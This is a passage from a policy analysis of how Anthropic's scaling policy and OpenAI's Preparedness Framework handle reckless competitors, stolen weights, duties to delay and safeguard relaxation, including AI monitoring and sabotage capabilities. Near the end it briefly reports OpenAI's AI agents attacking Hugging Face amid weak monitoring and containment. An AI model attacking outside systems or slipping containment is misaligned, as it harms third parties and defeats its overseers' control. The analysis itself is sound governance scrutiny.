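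The condition about catastrophe is harder to satisfy. Anthropic wrote that there would be a "significant risk" of catastrophe through misuse if a malicious or careless actor deployed a stolen ASL-3 model, but a significant risk can be well short of likely. Even a theft that everyone knew about might therefore have left the restrictions in place, unless Beta was also doing something much more alarming with the model.

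If Anthropic doesn't know about the theft, it has no evidence to take to a government, and any pause continues. Suspecting a theft doesn't help much. If there is a 40% chance that Beta has the weights, and Beta could cause the catastrophe only with them, the chance of a catastrophe by this route is at most 40%. If Beta would cause one half the time it had the weights, the chance is 20%. Neither figure makes a catastrophe likely in the ordinary sense.

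Once Anthropic had confirmed the theft, it could consult the authorities, who might know more about Beta's plans. They might also ask Anthropic to keep quiet, which it could do because it had promised to explain itself publicly only "to the extent possible." The public could then have seen the restrictions loosened without learning why. Other developers were slightly more likely to find out, because for ASL-3 models Anthropic promised a process for sharing information with other labs about incidents, including national security threats, subject to security and legal constraints. A state's theft of weights could well have counted as such an incident. The ASL-3 requirements in version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy don't include this process.

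If Anthropic is Gamma, the bystander, it depends on someone else to report the theft. An intelligence agency might know about it, so Anthropic could in principle have learned of it through its duty to consult governments. But Anthropic would consult them only if it already suspected an emergency.

### A stolen model under versions 2.0 to 2.2

If Beta copies a model that has already passed a capability threshold, Beta should also count as having passed it under the footnote, although the words "on track to imminently pass" suggest a developer making progress through its own research. Anthropic defined a threshold as a level of capability, regardless of how a developer reached it, and Beta's copy is as capable as the original. The footnote also addressed the risk from a model without safeguards, which is the same whether Beta trained the model or stole it.

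Anthropic had considered a related case, in which somebody stole a model and improved it until it crossed a threshold. When Anthropic tested whether a model was safely below the threshold, it left some margin for this. A thief who did this would pass the threshold on any reading. The policy left unintended ambiguities to the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy.

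The threshold for the ability to speed up AI progress dramatically is harder to apply to theft. Anthropic measured progress by the effective training compute of the world's most capable model. Effective compute counts improvements in algorithms as well as raw computing power. Anthropic estimated past growth at 35 times a year, so two years' progress in one would mean growth of 35², or 1,225 times, which it rounded to about 1,000. A stolen copy would not raise this figure, because it is no more capable than the original. Beta would have the same potentially dangerous model, but if it had few chips, it might not be able to speed up progress that much.

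Beta's actions also had to pose a serious risk to the world. Under its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic didn't try to stop state programmes that specifically targeted the company, because it expected testing to confirm that an ASL-3 model "would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm". If that was right, Anthropic would struggle to argue that a state with a stolen copy was a serious danger. The argument would be stronger if the model needed protection against states but didn't get it, or if Beta was likely to pass the copy to terrorists.

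Even where all the conditions hold, the increase in risk may not be small, contrary to the footnote's assumption. Most criminals and terrorists can't use a model that Beta keeps secret, but they could use one that Anthropic sells with weaker safeguards to many customers.

Anthropic could also benefit from its own security failure if it were the victim of a theft. Suppose it had paused training because its security wasn't good enough, and Beta then stole the model. Beta would have a dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, and Anthropic could cite this as a reason to lower the security standard and resume training, even though better security could still protect the weights from other thieves. The footnote did not exclude dangers that came from Anthropic's own stolen model.

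The footnote has no effect while Anthropic is unaware of the theft. Suspected theft causes more trouble than it did under version 1.0, because Anthropic set no standard of proof and a judgment that a rival is "on track" is always a forecast. A company that wanted to proceed might decide that a 40% chance of theft was enough to invoke the footnote.

Anthropic had a cautious rule for its own models, which was to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show otherwise. Applying the same rule to rivals would be reckless, because Anthropic could rarely rule out a secret theft and so would almost always have a reason to lower its safeguards. Even with full access to its own model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that confidently ruling out one of its research thresholds was "becoming increasingly difficult". If the stolen weights were Anthropic's own, it would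 at least know what the model could do and would only have to find out whether Beta had it.

Having to publish a change of policy would have somewhat discouraged Anthropic from acting on a hunch. People would have asked why it was lowering its safeguards, and mentioning a suspected theft would have alerted Beta and embarrassed Anthropic. But once it had confirmed the theft, Anthropic could have met its obligations by acknowledging the general level of risk from AI and making its case to the US government in private.

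Gamma would then know only that a careful developer had weakened its protections. If Gamma's own policy had a similar exception, it might treat Anthropic as the reckless rival and lower its own safeguards too, without knowing about Beta.

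## Anthropic's commitments related to competitors since February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, in force from 24 February 2026, replaced a general duty to stop if safeguards fell short with a promise to delay in only two situations, both of which depend on competitors. The earlier duty had an exception, set out in a footnote, that applied when a rival was reckless. If Anthropic couldn't tell whether a rival was reckless, the exception didn't apply and its safeguards stayed in place. Under version 3.0, if Anthropic can't tell where its rivals stand, the duty to delay usually doesn't begin.

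Anthropic has revised its policy four times since February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It was apparently still current on 12 November, when Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found nothing on the company's policy page more recent than an August risk report. The competitor commitments are in Appendix A, and the changelog lists no changes to the three scenarios there.

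### Why Anthropic gave up the general duty

Besides the collective action problem, Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. One was that its capability thresholds had turned out to be hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but because it was uncertain about the risk, it had a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

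Anthropic also cited governments' greater interest in competitiveness and growth than in safety, and it doubted that it could build the strongest safeguards alone. RAND's highest security level, SL5, is meant to stop the top-priority operations of the world's most capable hacking organisations. RAND describes SL5 as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community.

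Anthropic could have defined its highest safety levels so loosely that it was sure to meet them. It rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy and instead rewrote the policy before its models reached those levels, which is more honest than quietly weakening the definitions. But difficulty alone doesn't justify the rewrite, because the old policy already called for a pause if Anthropic couldn't build safeguards in time. Anthropic also has to argue that a pause would do harm if competitors carried on. One of its executives told TIME that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

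### Company plans and industry-wide recommendations

The new policy is organised around four dangerous capabilities. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and one concerns automating research. For each, Anthropic sets out what it plans to do itself and what it recommends for the whole industry.

For help with known types of weapon, Anthropic's commitments differ little from the industry-wide standard. It will keep its existing protections and expects to meet the standard continuously. For automated research, the difference is large. Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders, including AI systems. It will also pursue unconventional security research, test its models' alignment systematically, and try to find more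 ways around its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them do.

Anthropic's recommendation for the industry is much harder to meet. A developer should make a strong argument that nobody, including a team backed by a leading state, would become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. The argument must also cover malicious employees with the highest level of access, and Anthropic expects this to require controls that even the chief executive can't bypass. Finally, it must show that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own.

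Anthropic could carry out every one of its plans and still be unable to make the argument it recommends, because the plans mostly describe work it will do, while the recommendations describe a result that a developer has to demonstrate. It treats the detailed goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a separate public document, as targets, not hard commitments. In April 2026 it reported that it had launched the planned security research, and it replaced that goal with more detailed ones.

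### What counts as a highly capable model

Both duties to delay apply to what Anthropic calls highly capable models, which are those it concludes have crossed its threshold for automating AI research. It can conclude this by finding either that its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it takes to mean within a factor of five, or that AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because of automation.

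For the second finding, Anthropic must observe or expect progress in overall AI capabilities at twice the normal rate. The rate must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. It must be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Doubling means two years' progress in one. If a normal year triples both computing power and efficiency, the combined gain is ninefold, and a year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9²).

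Doubling researchers' productivity isn't enough, since progress may not grow in proportion to the work put in. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports on a METR investigation in which Anthropic staff with access to the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Yet the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising at only 1.9 times their earlier rate.

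In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that the threshold is crossed only if the overall pace of progress increases. If progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI tools, and the tools bring it back to the old rate, Anthropic doesn't count the threshold as crossed, even though AI has doubled progress compared with what it would have been. Anthropic revised the threshold again in version 3.4. The threshold determines when the commitments in Appendix A apply, so changing its definition can postpone the duty to delay without any change to the appendix.

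Even people with inside access have struggled to say whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. In its August risk report, the company put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Zinner reports that METR read the unredacted version and calculated 1.97 from the company's figures. METR thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view. METR's later estimate of 1.9 had a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, too wide to settle the question.

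On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. A day earlier, it had written that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, didn't meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner argues that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where Anthropic expects its research to go. The difference matters less for Appendix A, because the scenario in which Anthropic leads includes models it "will imminently develop". But the filing doesn't give a date or identify the future models.

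### The three scenarios in Appendix A

Each scenario combines a situation, a standard of evidence and a commitment.

| Scenario | What must hold | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has a highly capable model or will imminently develop one, and it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop one | To require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and to delay development and deployment as needed until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
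| Competitors have strong safety measures | Anthropic has "strong evidence" that every competitor with a highly capable frontier model, or soon to develop one, can make strong arguments that it has contained catastrophic risk | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk for its own highly capable models, and to delay until it can |
| General upleveling | Anthropic has "strong evidence" that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

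When Anthropic is in the lead, its duty to wait is hard to start and easy to end. It begins only if Anthropic has clear evidence that something won't happen soon at any competitor, which would require some knowledge of competitors' unreleased models. Anthropic can then end the wait once it stops believing that its lead is significant, without having to show that anybody has caught up. It gives no figures for "soon" or "significant".

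The commitment limits how long Anthropic must wait, and that wait may be too short to finish the safety work. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead and considers a lead of less than two months insignificant. If its competitors keep working while it waits, it loses a month of lead every month, and the commitment to wait ends after four months. If the strong argument would take eight months to prepare, Anthropic may go ahead with half the work done. In general, if L is the lead, s is the shortest lead that Anthropic considers significant, and T is the time the argument needs, Anthropic has promised to wait for T or L − s, whichever is shorter.

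Amodei says the American companies are usually a few months apart, and a lead that short may not trigger the duty at all. OpenAI's public target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028. Such a target from a rival might support a claim that Anthropic is well ahead, but it would hardly be clear evidence, because a company can beat its own target or keep its real progress secret.

The commitment to match careful competitors doesn't depend on a lead, so it could bind Anthropic even in a close race. But it applies only if every relevant competitor qualifies. If there are five, and Anthropic is independently 95% sure of each, it is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, sure of all five. One secretive competitor could prevent the commitment from applying, however careful the others are. If several developers adopted this clause, they might all keep weak safeguards while each waited for strong evidence about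 the others.

Anthropic hopes that developers will provide that evidence through the "legible demonstrations" it asks for, but it also has reasons to keep information secret. It redacted much of what METR wrote about Anthropic's acceleration. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions partly on the grounds that the details could help others go faster. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. Withholding the details is reasonable if rivals are reckless, but it also leaves any careful rivals with less evidence to rely on.

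The upleveling commitment is the least demanding. It applies to ordinary models as well as highly capable ones, and a single competitor's example is enough to trigger it. But Anthropic doesn't have to act if doing so would mean spending more than the competitor did. Even when it does have to act, it can keep training and selling its models while it catches up.

None of the three scenarios requires a delay when Anthropic is level with a careless competitor or behind one, which is the situation Anthropic feared when it rewrote the policy. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover, and version 3.1 makes explicit that it is free to do so, though a company can pause without a policy. Anthropic is certainly willing to delay sometimes. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that in November 2026 it put off training its next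 model by at least six weeks.

Anthropic acknowledges that it will often have to use its "best judgment" about which scenario applies, which is in some tension with the scenarios' requirement of clear or strong evidence. If Anthropic lacks information about its rivals, it can hardly have such evidence, and read literally, the scenarios would then give it no duty to delay. "Best judgment" could also be read more generously, to mean that Anthropic will sometimes act as if a scenario applies even when the evidence falls short.

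### Going ahead because others will

When Anthropic decides to continue, it must explain the decision in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. In the report, it estimates the risk that remains after its safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. It may also use what it calls marginal risk analysis, arguing that its risks are relatively lower given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems".

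If Anthropic has found that AI systems like its own are imposing a high level of risk across the industry, and its case for moving forward rests partly on marginal risk, it must also describe what it knows about its competitors' capabilities and safeguards and how the comparison affected its assessment. It must set out the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

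If the argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it and then inform the board and the Trust. The Trust can now refuse approval, which gives it more power than it had under versions 2.0 to 2.2, when Anthropic only had to consult it before adding or changing an exception.

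The check has some weaknesses. Anthropic decides for itself whether an argument played a major or minor role. Because the approval applies to the report, Anthropic can start using a model internally between reports and review that decision in the next one. The board could also remove the approval rule from the policy after consulting the Trust, without needing its consent.

Anthropic must bring in at least one outside reviewer if a Risk Report covers highly capable models and its public version omits too much for readers to meaningfully judge its conclusions. The reviewer receives a nearly complete copy and publishes comments on the reasoning and the redactions. Reviewers can't block a decision, but they could say publicly that Anthropic's claims about its competitors were poorly supported.

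### Criticism and defence of the rewrite

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic is no longer committed to holding back potentially unsafe models if someone else releases one first. He argues that the company broke promises people had relied on, making it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another in future. He credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it needed to break the old policy.

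The October 2024 footnote already allowed something close to that. Version 3.0 goes further than his summary suggests. Anthropic may continue even if no rival has done so first, as long as it has neither clear evidence that it leads nor strong evidence that all its close rivals are careful.

In a follow-up post, Mowshowitz calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He points out that Anthropic can change the text at any time and that a "strong argument" is a flexible standard. He is too dismissive of Appendix A, where Anthropic states plainly that it will delay in certain circumstances. But he is right that the policy depends on trust, since Anthropic itself judges whether the argument is strong, how large its lead is and how safe its competitors are.

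Mowshowitz also cites two other critics. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster and AI policy analyst, thinks voluntary self-governance has largely failed if Anthropic doesn't follow its own recommendations at least while it is in front. Anthropic has partly answered this by promising to meet a similar standard when it leads, but only if it has clear evidence of its lead. A LessWrong commenter called aysja thinks it is a further sign of failure that Anthropic doesn't trust its own measurements of the capabilities that might trigger a pause. This is a serious objection to Appendix A, because a company that struggles to measure its own models will find it even harder to judge models it can't test.

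In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) expects people to be upset that Anthropic is moving away from binding itself. He replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The second point is a fair description of the 2024 footnote, but not of the 2023 emergency clause, which was much narrower.

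Criticism continued through the autumn. In October Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, included the rewrite in a list of decisions that made him question what kind of company Anthropic was. Amodei responded by listing costly decisions Anthropic had made for safety, including delaying the Mythos model and refusing to sell to Chinese companies, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. His list is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up money for safety, but competitors can't use it to predict when Anthropic will do so again, as they should be able to with a policy.

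A group including several Nobel laureates declared on 18 November that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* attributes the statement to the Center for AI Safety, while Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) attributes it to the Future of Life Institute. Among other things, the signatories objected to the changes to the policy.

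Amodei made a much broader promise the next day, when Anthropic's shares began trading. He said the company would pace the training and deployment of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). He made no exception for competitors. Taken literally, this restores the kind of general duty that Anthropic gave up in February, and it conflicts with version 3.4 of the policy, which the company still follows. Anthropic would have to amend the policy to turn his promise into a rule that outsiders could check.

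### A theft while Anthropic is in the lead

Suppose Anthropic is Alpha. It has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, so it delays release while it prepares its safety argument. Beta then copies the weights without leaving a trace.

Anthropic's duty to delay continues because it still believes it has a significant lead. In the earlier example, it would still wait the full four months. Anthropic justified waiting on the grounds that a delay has few downsides when no rival is close, but a rival is now close. The delay still has some use, because Beta's copy doesn't make Anthropic's own model any safer to sell to millions of customers.

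The safety argument itself would now be wrong. It is supposed to show that theft of the weights won't make anybody significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, and Anthropic might argue this by describing its excellent security. It could then release the model, sincerely believing that it had dealt with theft, while Beta was running a copy.

The theft might also end the duty without being discovered. Beta could use the copy to speed up its own research and announce an impressive model after two months. Anthropic would correctly conclude that its lead was no longer significant and stop waiting, but it would be mistaken about why Beta was catching up.

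If Anthropic suspects that a competitor has stolen its model weights but can't confirm it, the effect on its duty to delay depends on whether it is already delaying. Suppose Anthropic is 95% sure that no competitor will soon develop a comparable model through its own research, and thinks there is a 40% chance that one has stolen the weights. If the two are independent, the chance that its lead is intact is 0.95 × 0.6, or 57%. That is far short of clear evidence of a lead, so the duty wouldn't begin. But if Anthropic was already delaying, it might still believe, on balance, that it had a significant lead, and the duty would continue.

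This reading assumes that Anthropic needs clear evidence only at the start. One could also argue that the scenario must hold throughout, so that a serious suspicion would end the duty at any time. The wording favours the first reading, because Anthropic gave the delay its own end point, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". But belief is a loose standard too, since a company that is 57% sure of something might say either that it believes it or that it doesn't know.

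Once Anthropic has confirmed the theft and expects Beta to run the model, it can stop delaying. The theft defeats the argument Anthropic was supposed to make, because Anthropic can no longer claim to have kept the weights safe, but it also releases Anthropic from having to make that argument.

Anthropic wouldn't have to use this release. The release doesn't define a lead, so if Beta has few chips and can't train a successor, Anthropic might reasonably think it still has a significant lead in AI research as a whole, and could continue to wait even though Beta has the model. A company that wanted to proceed could just as reasonably compare only the two copies and find no lead.

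Anthropic has no duty to announce that a delay under Appendix A has ended, or why. But if it relied on Beta's recklessness to justify going ahead, the marginal-risk rules could make the theft harder to hide. Anthropic would have to describe what it knew about Beta in its Risk Report and, if that argument played a major role, get approval from its board and the Trust. At least 200 employees would see the complete report. An outside reviewer might also see it, but would have to keep confidential details secret. The public might see only a notice that Anthropic had removed something.

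People could also disagree about the word "unavoidably" in Anthropic's definition of marginal risk, because the definition doesn't specify when a risk must be unavoidable. Better security might have prevented the theft, so a critic on the board could object to treating the danger from Beta's copy as a reason to accept more danger from Anthropic. Others could reply that the risk is unavoidable now, whoever is to blame, because nobody can retrieve the copy.

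### Whether a thief "develops" a model

Anthropic's lead scenario requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon "develop" a highly capable model. As with "building" in OpenAI's Charter, it is unclear whether this includes copying a model. If it doesn't, Anthropic could know about Beta's copy and still satisfy the scenario, as long as no competitor was close to training such a model itself. But that would make little difference, because Anthropic would no longer believe it had a significant lead and the duty would end at once.

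Whether running a stolen model counts as developing it matters more for the commitment to match careful competitors. Suppose Anthropic and two careful rivals all have highly capable models, and Anthropic learns that another company, Beta, is running a stolen one without safeguards. If Beta counts as having developed the model, not every relevant competitor is careful, and Anthropic no longer has to match the two careful rivals. If only developers that trained their own models count, Anthropic must still match them, and delay if necessary.

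The broad reading, which counts a thief as a developer, fits Anthropic's general worry about reckless developers setting the pace. The strict reading better keeps standards high, since one thief couldn't release three careful companies from their promises to one another. Anthropic would have to choose between the two readings, and people would have less reason to dispute its choice if it decided before a theft.

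It is also unclear whether Beta is a "competitor". A state intelligence agency that stole a model for its own use wouldn't compete for customers, and might never have developed an AI model. Yet it might give Anthropic a far stronger reason to reconsider its delay than another start-up would.

The definition of "highly capable" adds another complication. Under the test of replacing Anthropic's researchers, a copy is as capable as the original if Beta can run it at a similar cost. But Anthropic may also find that it has met the threshold because of its overall pace of research, as it did in November 2026. Stealing Claude Mythos 5.2 then would have given Beta a model that Anthropic didn't consider highly capable. Stealing one of Anthropic's more advanced unreleased models could have been much more serious, but outsiders would have had little basis for judging whether that model met the threshold.

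### Security against attackers outside a safety regime

The security Anthropic recommends for highly capable models depends on who might steal them. Anthropic expects a developer to need roughly SL4, the second highest of RAND's five security levels, and says the developer should defend against the strongest plausible attackers that are not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. Developers bound by such a regime wouldn't need to treat each other as threats to their model weights.

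Without such a regime, a developer has to consider every capable state and company. As more of them join the regime, the recommended level of security could fall. This would save money and might encourage countries to join, but it would be risky if Beta joined and cheated. Suppose the regime includes all the leading states, and the strongest attackers outside it are criminal gangs. A developer could then follow Anthropic's recommendation with security that stops the gangs but not Beta. A credible regime would therefore have to check whether its members were running stolen models, as well as whether their own models were safe.

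The same weakness affects Anthropic when it is Gamma, a bystander about to develop its own highly capable model. If Alpha appears to have excellent safeguards and nobody knows about Beta, Anthropic may have strong evidence that all its relevant competitors are careful. It then has to delay until it can match Alpha's safeguards. Anthropic would be keeping its promise because of a false belief, although the public would benefit from the stronger safeguards.

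Nothing changes for Anthropic when Alpha first suspects the theft, or when Alpha confirms it and tells no one. But once Alpha knows about the copy, it can no longer honestly argue that it has contained the risk from stolen weights. Anthropic would still be treating that argument as the standard Anthropic had to meet.

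## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: adjusting safeguards when a rival has none

Since April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer has a dangerous model and doesn't protect it properly. Anthropic dropped its own exception for reckless rivals in February 2026, and its conditions were never as detailed as OpenAI's. OpenAI must first confirm that the other developer's model is dangerous and poorly protected. It can't do this while a theft stays hidden, so the difficult cases arise after it learns of the theft.

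### High and Critical capability

The framework is meant to prevent severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could cause such harm and sets two thresholds for each. A model with High capability significantly increases an existing danger, while one with Critical capability creates a new kind of threat.

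| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful vulnerabilities automatically | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
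| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher in 2024 a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Surpasses human research scientists, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

Every model with High capability needs security controls, such as strict limits on who can access it and round-the-clock monitoring for intrusions. If the capability is in biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI also needs safeguards against misuse before it offers the model to the public. These might include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring for suspicious users, or restricting access to people OpenAI trusts. A model with High capability in cybersecurity also needs protections against its own misbehaviour before OpenAI uses it widely inside the company. For self-improvement, High capability requires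 only the security controls.

The rule for Critical capability is much stricter. OpenAI must halt development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model, until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are enough and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can act without the group. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

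When OpenAI adopted these rules, it believed that even its best models couldn't yet pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity, even without safeguards. An exception for rivals without safeguards therefore had little immediate use. By August 2026 OpenAI had assessed several models as High in cybersecurity, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and in September it designated GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model, according to its *Path to Astra*. OpenAI could now save money by relaxing its expensive safeguards.

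### The clause and its four conditions

The clause concerns another developer that might "develop or release" a High or Critical system without safeguards comparable to those OpenAI has committed to. OpenAI reasons that this could significantly raise the risk of severe harm and limit how much its own safeguards can reduce that risk. It could then adjust the safeguards it requires, but only in the same capability area. For example, a rival's biology model without comparable safeguards would not justify weaker protection against cyberattacks.

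First, OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, which means establishing both that the rival's model is dangerous enough and that its safeguards fall short. A forecast isn't enough, whereas Anthropic's old footnote also covered a rival that was "on track to imminently pass" a threshold. OpenAI sets no standard of proof and names no outside judge, but it rightly takes on the burden of proof. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company has treated its own models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, so in both cases uncertainty leaves the stronger safeguards in place.

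The trigger is looser in other ways. The rival doesn't have to be malicious or ahead of OpenAI, and its safeguards only have to fall short of what OpenAI has promised, not of what the danger requires. If OpenAI had promised to block 99% of dangerous requests and a rival blocked 95%, OpenAI could perhaps argue that the rival's safeguards weren't comparable to its own. And because High capability covers a wide range, OpenAI could cite a rival's model that had barely reached the threshold as a reason for weaker safeguards on its own much more capable model.

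The second condition is that the adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The natural way to apply this is to measure how much risk weaker safeguards would add, given that the rival's model is already available. Suppose 100 people want a model's help to make a weapon, and 95 can already get it from a rival's unguarded public model. If the two models are equally useful, weaker safeguards at OpenAI could help at most five more people. This calculation leaves out anyone who would gain by combining the two models. OpenAI doesn't say how large an increase would be "meaningful".

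OpenAI must also publicly acknowledge that it is making the adjustment. It doesn't have to name the rival, give its reasons, or describe which safeguards it has weakened. In its April 2025 announcement, OpenAI wrote that it would "first" meet the conditions, which suggests the acknowledgement would come before the change, but the framework doesn't specify which comes first.

If OpenAI adjusts its safeguards, the framework requires it to keep them more protective than the rival's and to share information to validate that they are. The framework doesn't specify who would receive this information. It also doesn't specify when the adjustment would end, so OpenAI has no explicit duty to restore its safeguards if the rival improves its own.

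### Whether the conditions prevent a race to the bottom

In the clause, OpenAI promises to stay more protective than the other developer "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". Under this promise, OpenAI can't lower its safeguards to the level of the least careful developer or below, but it can still move most of the way there.

Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests and a reckless rival's block 60%. OpenAI could drop to 61% and still be more protective than the rival by this measure. Every other careful developer could use the same rule and the same rival to justify the same drop. None would be the worst in the industry, but together they would offer many more ways to get dangerous help than before.

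The limit on overall risk is supposed to prevent this, and might if OpenAI applied it strictly. But a developer that considers only its own adjustment may find each small step acceptable, and the result could be the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum warned about.

Safeguards also differ in kind, which makes it hard to judge whose are "more protective." OpenAI might monitor its customers better, while a rival's model refuses more requests. Each company could then honestly believe that the other was less careful, and each could weaken its own safeguards under a clause like OpenAI's.

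There is still a reasonable case for such a clause. Safeguards hinder some legitimate users, since a model that refuses to discuss dangerous viruses will sometimes refuse a vaccine researcher. If anyone can download an equally capable model without restrictions, those refusals may prevent very little harm. A public adjustment would also draw attention to the rival that released a model without safeguards.

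One early critic of the framework accepted much of this reasoning but wanted OpenAI to name the reckless developer and explain what it was doing wrong. The critic also suggested that a trusted third party check that OpenAI's model is no more capable than the rival's and that OpenAI's protections clearly include everything the rival has. These changes would fix several of the weaknesses above. The first check would stop OpenAI from using a weak rival to justify weak safeguards on a powerful model, and the second would mean that two developers whose protections merely differed couldn't both use the clause against each other.

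Tightening the clause wouldn't entirely stop rivals from influencing OpenAI's decisions, because the Safety Advisory Group already considers them in its ordinary work. When it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it weighs the "baseline risk from other deployments", using a review of other companies' deployed models and public evidence of their safeguards. None of the clause's four conditions applies to this step. The group could find a safeguard sufficient partly because other companies' models already pose the same danger, and OpenAI wouldn't have to announce that it had adjusted anything. OpenAI does promise to publish the reasoning behind major deployments, though it may summarise or redact it.

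### Use so far and the rewrite of 2026

OpenAI doesn't appear to have invoked the clause. It would have had to say so publicly, and the safety changes it announced in the second half of 2026 mostly made its requirements stricter. The lack of an announcement is weaker evidence that the Safety Advisory Group hasn't taken rivals' models into account, because the group can do so without announcing it.

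On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced it would change the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave two main reasons. The company's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI planned to "evolve" the framework to bring its new safeguards together across training and deployment. It described those safeguards in detail, along with pauses in training, but didn't mention the clause about rivals.

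*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) described the plan as a rewrite of a document that mostly dates from December 2023. The clause about rivals is newer and unrelated to the problems that led to the rewrite, which were weak monitoring and containment inside OpenAI's own research programme. OpenAI could therefore rewrite most of the framework and leave the clause untouched.

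The new safeguards could nevertheless make OpenAI more tempted to use the clause. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the model activity it monitors, so a rival that skipped this monitoring could do about a fifth more of that work with the same chips. Under competitive pressure, the rival's advantage would give OpenAI a reason to look for evidence that the rival was reckless.

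In the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical capability. But when it designated Astra as Critical on 1 September 2026, it still directed readers to the 2025 version. Four weeks later, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was "working on a framework to codify these practices". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November 2026, describes safety reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use and then to the public. No new version of the Preparedness Framework appears to have come out by 1 December, so the clause presumably remains in force.

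The safety cases could make the clause harder to use. A safety case, which other industries use for aircraft and nuclear plants, is a structured argument, based on evidence, that an activity's risks are acceptable. A rival's recklessness isn't evidence that OpenAI's training run is safe, although it might be a reason to accept more risk. If OpenAI keeps the clause in a framework built on safety cases, it will need to explain whether a rival's conduct can make up for a weak case.

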